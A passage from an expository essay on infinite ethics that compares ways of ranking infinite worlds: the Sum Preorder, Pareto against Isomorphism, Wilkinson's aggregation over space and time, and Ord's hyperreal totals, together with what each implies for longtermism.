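By the Sum Preorder, World 1 is better than World 2, because everyone in group A gains and nobody loses. If we pair each person in group A with one in group B and transfer two units within each pair, World 1 becomes the zero world. By Restricted Transfers, the zero world should then also be better than World 2. But compared with World 2, everyone in group A loses one unit in the zero world and everyone in group B gains two. The total gain and the total loss are both infinite, so the Sum Preorder gives no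 ranking.

Goodman and Lederman repair the principle by restricting it to comparisons with the zero world. If U is better than the zero world, it remains so after any restricted transfers. This is enough for Lauwers and Vallentyne's proof. The differences between Alternating and Ones are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Suppose that a world with these values is better than the zero world. If we set aside one person at −1 and pair off everyone else, transfers can bring all the pairs to 0. The resulting world has one person at −1 and everyone else at 0, so by Sum it is worse than the zero world, which contradicts the restricted principle. Alternating therefore isn't better than Ones, and the same argument with the signs reversed shows that it isn't worse.

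The theorem is number 6 in the preprint of Lauwers and Vallentyne's paper, but Goodman and Lederman cite it as Theorem 5. The repair makes the theorem correct, but Goodman and Lederman doubt that anyone would accept the new principle without already accepting the Sum Preorder.

### A weaker form of impartiality

Goodman and Lederman have their own argument for incomparability, which doesn't use Zero Independence. It starts from Permutation Invariance, the principle that applying the same rearrangement to two worlds doesn't change their ranking. They note that others, including Jonsson and Martin Peterson in a 2020 paper, have called this Isomorphism Invariance. The principle is weaker than Hamkins and Montero's Isomorphism, under which rearranging only one of the worlds makes no difference either.

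The soccer team shows how much weaker. Give every player the talent of the next player up, both before and after training:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | …, −1, 0, 1, … | …, 0, 1, 2, … |
| Trained team | …, 0, 1, 2, … | …, 1, 2, 3, … |

The shift turns the untrained team into the trained one, and the trained team into one trained twice. So by Permutation Invariance, if the first round of training improves the team, the second does too. Strong Pareto implies that both rounds improve it, so the two principles don't conflict here. A theorist can therefore keep Pareto without treating any particular player as special.

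The two principles together rule out a complete ranking, a result that Goodman and Lederman credit to Askell. Suppose that infinitely many people live in the north, including Nora, and infinitely many live in the south. Consider three worlds:

| | Nora | Other northerners | Southerners |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| North without Nora | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 1 |

1. Suppose that North is better than South. If northerners and southerners swap levels in both worlds, North becomes South and South becomes North. By Permutation Invariance, South is then better than North, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, South can't be better than North.
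2. Suppose instead that they are equally good. North is better than North without Nora, by Strong Pareto, so South is better than North without Nora too.
3. Now let the other northerners swap levels with the southerners, while Nora stays at 0. South becomes North without Nora, and vice versa. So North without Nora is better than South, which contradicts step 2.

North and South are therefore incomparable. Hamkins and Montero would call all three worlds equally good and give up Strong Pareto. Anyone who wants to rank every such world and keep Strong Pareto has to give up Permutation Invariance and accept that it matters which people have which levels. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) measures infinite totals with the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinite numbers of different sizes. In its theory, rearranging infinitely many values in a list can change the total.

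### How much an additive theory can rank

We can know that a ranking must be incomplete without knowing how many worlds it must leave unranked. A theory that ranked two worlds only when one was a Pareto improvement on the other would satisfy both principles. But it couldn't rank a world with ten people at 1 and everyone else at 0 above a world where only one person, who isn't among those ten, is at 1 and everyone else is at 0. Goodman and Lederman therefore look for the largest ranking that satisfies their axioms, meaning one that includes every "at least as good as" comparison found in any ranking that satisfies them.

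If 0 and 1 are the only possible welfare levels, Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance are enough to make the Sum Preorder the largest. For worlds that each contain finitely many welfare levels, Lauwers and Vallentyne add an axiom called Quasi-Independence. It requires that if one world is at least as good as another, and we average each of them person by person with the same third world, using the same weights, then the first average is at least as good as the second. This axiom excludes some egalitarian views, but an additive theorist has little reason to object to it.

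Their method settles the comparison between Ones and Alternating. Suppose that Alternating is at least as good as Ones. We can divide the people at 0 into two infinite groups, giving three groups at levels 2, 0 and 0. By Permutation Invariance, we can give the 2s to any one of the three groups, since rearranging people leaves Ones unchanged. So all three versions are at least as good as Ones, and by Quasi-Independence their average is too. But the average gives everyone 2/3, which is worse than Ones by Strong Pareto, so Alternating is not at least as good as Ones.

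The opposite supposition, that Ones is at least as good as Alternating, fails in the same way. If we divide the people at 2 into two infinite groups, the average of the three versions now gives everyone 4/3, and Ones can't be at least as good as that. So the two worlds are incomparable, and the argument doesn't require Zero Independence or a transfer principle.

The theorem doesn't extend to worlds with infinitely many levels of welfare. Suppose that infinitely many people gain one unit each, while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The losses add up to infinity, so the Sum Preorder doesn't rank the two worlds. But for any given amount, however small, only finitely many people lose more than that. Goodman and Lederman describe a larger ranking that counts this change as an improvement. This ranking satisfies all three of their axioms, and it satisfies Zero Independence because it depends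 only on how much each person gains or loses.

The repaired transfer principle would forbid this ranking. We can set aside the person who loses 1 and use the gains to cancel everyone else's losses until nobody else is above or below zero. That leaves a single loss, which can't be better than no change. If we think the original change was an improvement, we have a reason to reject even the repaired principle. Goodman and Lederman leave open whether any largest ranking exists once worlds can contain infinitely many levels.

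## The dispute's place in infinite ethics and longtermism

Longtermism is roughly the view that the moral value of our present actions depends mainly on their possible effects on the far future. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, derive the most direct argument for it from a view with three parts:

- It is additive. The value of an outcome is the sum of the values at its locations.
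- It is impartial. Every location has the same weight in the sum, wherever and whenever it is.
- It is risk-neutral. The value of an option is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up.

They call this combination risk-neutral totalism. If a good future would contain a quadrillion happy lives, raising its probability by one in a billion is worth a million happy lives in expectation, which is more good than most actions can do for people alive today.

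The longtermist argument depends on totals that we can compare, which an infinite future may not have. Vallentyne and Kagan's principles offer a way to compare infinite worlds without totals. But if we apply Isomorphism to people, the argument can fail, and so can the ordinary belief that helping someone makes the world better.

### Whether helping anyone makes a difference

Suppose that welfare comes in whole-number levels and that a countable infinity of people live at each level. A rescue raises Ann from level 10 to level 60. Every level still has infinitely many people, so the worlds with and without the rescue have the same pattern of welfare. Isomorphism implies that the two worlds are equally good, but Strong Pareto implies that the world with the rescue is better.

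This follows from the definitions alone and holds for any finite number of people. Preventing a famine would leave the world no better than causing one. Helping a trillion future people would be no better than helping one person now, because neither would improve the world.

Cosmology gives some reason to take the supposition seriously. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that if the influential but disputed theory of cosmic inflation is true, the universe almost certainly contains infinitely many near-perfect duplicates of any local event. Infinitely many people would then lead lives almost exactly like Ann's.

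The derivation can fail if the pairing that Isomorphism requires has to respect positions in space and time. Pairing people by welfare level alone would usually change the distances between them. If welfare is scattered irregularly, there may be no way to shift or turn the whole pattern so that the world with the rescue matches the world without it. Isomorphism then doesn't imply that the two worlds are equally good. But this way of blocking the derivation requires locations with a natural structure, which people lack.

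Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion, which he calls infinitarian paralysis, by a different argument. He considers worlds where infinitely many locations have at least some fixed positive value and infinitely many have at most the corresponding negative value. Such a world contains infinite good and infinite bad, and a finite change affects neither amount. If there is any positive probability that we live in such a world, the expected amounts of good and bad are infinite whatever we do.

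We can avoid Bostrom's argument, at least for an isolated rescue, by comparing worlds person by person instead of by their totals. SBI1 does this, and it ranks the world where Ann is rescued higher. But this doesn't help someone who applies Isomorphism to people, because the derivation never used totals. They might say instead that agents should consider only the effects they cause. Bostrom objects that a rule like this could oblige us to act even when the act doesn't change the total value of the world.

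Bostrom cites *With Infinite Utility, More Needn't Be Better* only in a note, as evidence that the Basic Idea is controversial. His main complaints about Vallentyne and Kagan's approach are different. One is that it only ranks worlds, without measuring how much better one is than another, so it can't tell us which risks to take. He gives an example with two options:

A: 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, … for certain
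B: 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, … with probability p, and otherwise 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

If the entries are successive days, Vallentyne and Kagan's principles for ordered locations rank B's better outcome above A. But a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how large p must be for B to be worth choosing.

### Askell's choice of Pareto

Askell discusses Hamkins and Montero and retells the soccer example with people. She credits Luc Van Liedekerke with an earlier version of the conflict, published in 1995, that uses only two levels of value. She reports that most theorists respond by rejecting indifference to infinite rearrangements, and she names Hamkins and Montero among the exceptions. She keeps the Pareto principle for people and concludes that most infinite worlds are incomparable. Her argument also covers worlds whose populations overlap only partly or not at all. This matters in practice because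 our actions often affect who will exist.

For an isolated rescue, Askell's view gives the ordinary answer. But when infinitely many people would be better off under one option and infinitely many under the other, instructions to produce the best outcome may give no guidance. Askell argues that this creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible, even for theories that aren't consequentialist.

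### Ranking by regions of space and time

Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, rejects that much incomparability. In one of his examples, infinitely many people stand in a line, and we must let either every second person or every fifth person die:

Every second: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
Every fifth: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, …

If Isomorphism is applied to people, an outcome in which every second person dies is as good as one in which every fifth person dies, because infinitely many people live and infinitely many die in both. The Sum Preorder doesn't rank the two outcomes. Persons 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on do better if every fifth person dies, but persons 5, 15, 25 and so on do worse, so the gains and losses are both infinite. Wilkinson thinks that letting every second person die is obviously worse, and that a moral theory should be able to explain why.

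His method takes positions in space and time as the locations. It adds up the difference in value between the two worlds within a certain distance of a starting point, then keeps increasing that distance. One world is better if, from every starting point, its lead eventually becomes positive and stays positive. In the example, five of every ten people die in one outcome and two of every ten in the other, so the second outcome's lead grows by three lives for every ten people.

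Wilkinson defends this against the charge that an impartial theory should ignore where people are. He argues that impartiality requires indifference between two groups of beneficiaries only if the groups are equally large. If we count two infinite groups as equally large whenever we can pair off their members, impartiality requires indifference to infinite rearrangements. But we could also measure the size of infinite groups by how densely they are spread through space and time. Wilkinson doesn't cite Hamkins and Montero, but his argument is a reply to anyone who defends Isomorphism as a requirement of impartiality. It shows that someone who prefers pairing has to defend that choice, though not that density is the right measure.

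The price is Pareto for people. The soccer pattern shows how high the price can be. Let person k stand at position k with welfare k, for every whole number k. Now take one unit from everybody and move each person two places to the left:

| | Position −1 | Position 0 | Position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Person −1, welfare −1 | Person 0, welfare 0 | Person 1, welfare 1 |
| After | Person 1, welfare 0 | Person 2, welfare 1 | Person 3, welfare 2 |

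Every person is worse off, but every position has one more unit of welfare than before. By Wilkinson's method, the world has improved.

The method also does not reconcile Pareto with Isomorphism. Wilkinson accepts Pareto for positions, so he has to reject, as Vallentyne and Kagan do, the idea that only the pattern matters.

His first version of the method also fails in ordinary cases. Suppose Rita can either finish a paper that will save k lives or watch television. Her choice slightly changes when other people meet and have children, and therefore who lives in every later generation. Wilkinson models these later effects as an endless series of random gains and losses. The running difference between the two options starts at k and then drifts up and down. However large k is, the difference is practically certain to keep returning to zero, so neither option stays ahead permanently.

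Wilkinson strengthens his principle to rank such outcomes, but Rita still can't tell which choice will turn out better. He accepts this uncertainty because it also arises in a finite world. Wilkinson (2022) later modified theories of this kind to fit a relativistic universe.

### What survives of the case for longtermism

Tarsney and Wilkinson avoid Rita's problem by comparing probabilities instead of actual outcomes. Their paper is also a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). They start with the Sum of Differences principle, which adds the differences between two worlds location by location, much as the Sum Preorder does. If a location doesn't exist in one of the worlds, the principle gives it a value of 0 there.

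They then extend the principle to risky options. For each location and each level of value it might have, they subtract the probability of that level under the second option from its probability under the first, and multiply the difference by the level. They add up the results, and the first option is better if the sum is positive regardless of the order of addition.

This lets us ignore any location whose prospects are the same under both options. Rita's choice may alter infinitely many future lives, but if she has no evidence about which lives it will improve, their prospects may not differ between her options. One example is "Boltzmann brains", conscious brains that might form by random fluctuation long after the stars have died. Our actions might affect which of them appear, but we can't predict how. If all our predictable effects are finite, we can therefore reason as though only the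 part of the universe we predictably affect existed, and the case for longtermism works as it would in a finite world.

The dispute over Pareto matters directly here because Sum of Differences implies Strong Pareto. Anyone who applies Isomorphism to people therefore has to reject Sum of Differences. They also have to reject its verdict on Ann's rescue if infinitely many people live at every welfare level. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite Hamkins and Montero for the conflict between Pareto and Isomorphism, though they credit the result to Van Liedekerke. They favor Pareto, as do nearly all the proposals they survey.

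Their defence is less secure if we can predictably affect infinitely many people. They mention speculative theories on which our descendants could create new universes or run infinitely many computations. Even a tiny probability of this might matter, because an action that helps humanity survive would also make an infinite future population more likely.

Some of these cases are easy. Suppose an infinite population, all with welfare 1, will exist with probability 0.50 under one option and 0.51 under the other. Each possible person adds 0.01 to the difference in expected welfare, so the total difference is infinite and the second option is better. Such cases strengthen the argument for longtermism, since infinite gains outweigh any finite gain and almost all of them would come in the far future.

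But suppose that half the possible people would have welfare 1 and half would have −1. Then infinitely many terms are 0.01 and infinitely many are −0.01, so the sum depends on the order in which we add them, and the principle gives no ranking. Tarsney and Wilkinson find the same problem when an action could make future societies more equal, giving infinitely many people 3 or 4 units each instead of 2 or 6.

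In another of their hard cases, our choice determines which of two infinite populations might exist, but either would have infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at −1. They are tempted to call the options equally good, as a defender of Isomorphism would, but warn that generalising this judgment conflicts with Weak Pareto.

Using Isomorphism only for worlds with no people in common, the kind of case for which Asheim and colleagues argued, doesn't avoid the conflict. Suppose a second soccer team has entirely different players and the same pattern of talent. By the restricted principle, the original team before training is as good as the second team, and the second team is as good as the original team after training. By transitivity, training makes the original team no better.

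Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle ranks risky options only when the order of addition makes no difference. It therefore leaves open the cases Hong and Russell examine, in which one option is better in expectation for everyone but the other is sure to turn out better.

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that the possibility of infinite value either leaves the case for longtermism intact, strengthens it, or makes many real choices incomparable. In the last case, they think many people would reasonably give up risk-neutral totalism. The alternatives include discounting future welfare, giving more weight to people close to us, counting only people who will exist whatever we do, and ignoring very small probabilities. Each makes longtermism harder to defend. Tarsney and Wilkinson think each also has worse problems than the best versions of totalism for infinite cases, but they admit that nobody has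 yet identified the correct version.

### Hyperreal totals

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, published in September 2025, Toby Ord tries to restore the totals. He represents an infinite total by its sequence of finite partial sums. An endless series of 1s has the partial sums 1, 2, 3, …, which represent an infinite number called ω. An endless series of 2s has the total 2ω. Adding one unit anywhere raises a total by exactly 1, so a finite benefit still improves an infinite world.

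Ord's method applies to the soccer team, which he doesn't discuss, if we use the players' numbers as positions. For any n, we add the talents of players −n through n. Before training, the positive and negative talents cancel, so the sum is 0. Training gives each of these 2n + 1 players one more unit of talent, which raises the sum to 2n + 1. The hyperreal totals are therefore 0 before training and 2ω + 1 after it, an infinite improvement.

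Renumbering the trained team's positions by one puts the player whose talent is now 0 at position 0. Position 1 then has talent 1, position 2 has talent 2, and so on. The total is 0 again, although the renumbering changed no player's talent.

If we renumber the untrained team in the same way, its total falls to −(2ω + 1), and the gain from training is still 2ω + 1. So the method ranks the trained team higher as long as we compare each player with the same player before training. Hamkins and Montero see nothing special in that comparison, and hyperreal numbers give them no reason to change their minds.

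Ord compares the streams 1, 2, 3, … and 0, 1, 2, 3, …, where the second has a total value lower by ω. We can get the second from the first by adding a neutral period at the start, which sounds harmless, or by taking one unit from every period, which is worse by Pareto. Since both changes produce the same stream, Ord accepts that the delay makes things worse. He keeps Strong Pareto and finite anonymity and gives up indifference to infinite rearrangements.

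His method adds a way to handle risk. In Bostrom's example, option A and the better outcome of option B both have totals of about ω²/2, and they differ by only about 5ω/3. B's worse outcome has a total of just ω. Any ordinary probability of that outcome, however small, therefore outweighs B's advantage, so A is better unless p, the probability of B's better outcome, is 1 or infinitely close to it.

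But the method needs an order, and Ord says he can't see how to apply it to a set of people without positions. He therefore applies it to welfare spread through space, where the addition needs a starting point and physics doesn't supply a privileged one. Some totals also depend on an arbitrary choice in the construction of the hyperreals, so Ord accepts a comparison only if it holds on every such choice. His ranking of streams over time then matches that of the older overtaking criterion, which favors a stream if its running total eventually stays ahead.

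Ord's paper changed at least one reader's mind. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a 2026 response, Schmied describes having been disturbed by a 2022 essay by Joe Carlsmith. In the passages Schmied quotes, Carlsmith doubts that any simple, complete form of utilitarianism will survive the problem of infinite worlds. He writes that "we're not, as it were, a few papers away" from a solution, which he expects to require new mathematics and physics, and perhaps concepts beyond our present understanding.

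Schmied now finds this too pessimistic and thinks that Ord has resolved the paralysis. On Schmied's account, the method's main drawbacks all arise because rearranging an infinite sequence, or starting the addition somewhere else, preserves the number of terms only in Cantor's sense, the sense of size that produced the paralysis. So we should expect totals to change when we rearrange the terms.

This explains why we have to give up Isomorphism for people if we want finite help to count, but not why we should accept a ranking that depends on a starting point. The Sum Preorder also counts every finite improvement and needs no order or starting point, but it leaves more worlds unranked.

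A reader replying to Schmied gives an example of how much order can matter:

1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …
−1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, …

The running totals of both streams return to 0 at every second step, and in between the upper stream is ahead by a growing amount. Depending on how we construct the hyperreals, the two streams' totals are either equal or infinitely far apart, and adding a single 0 to the start of both streams switches between these results. This is a serious objection to choosing one construction and trusting its totals. It is a weaker objection to Ord's cautious approach. On that approach, with or without the extra 0, the upper stream is at least as good as the lower one, and it is indeterminate whether the upper stream is better.
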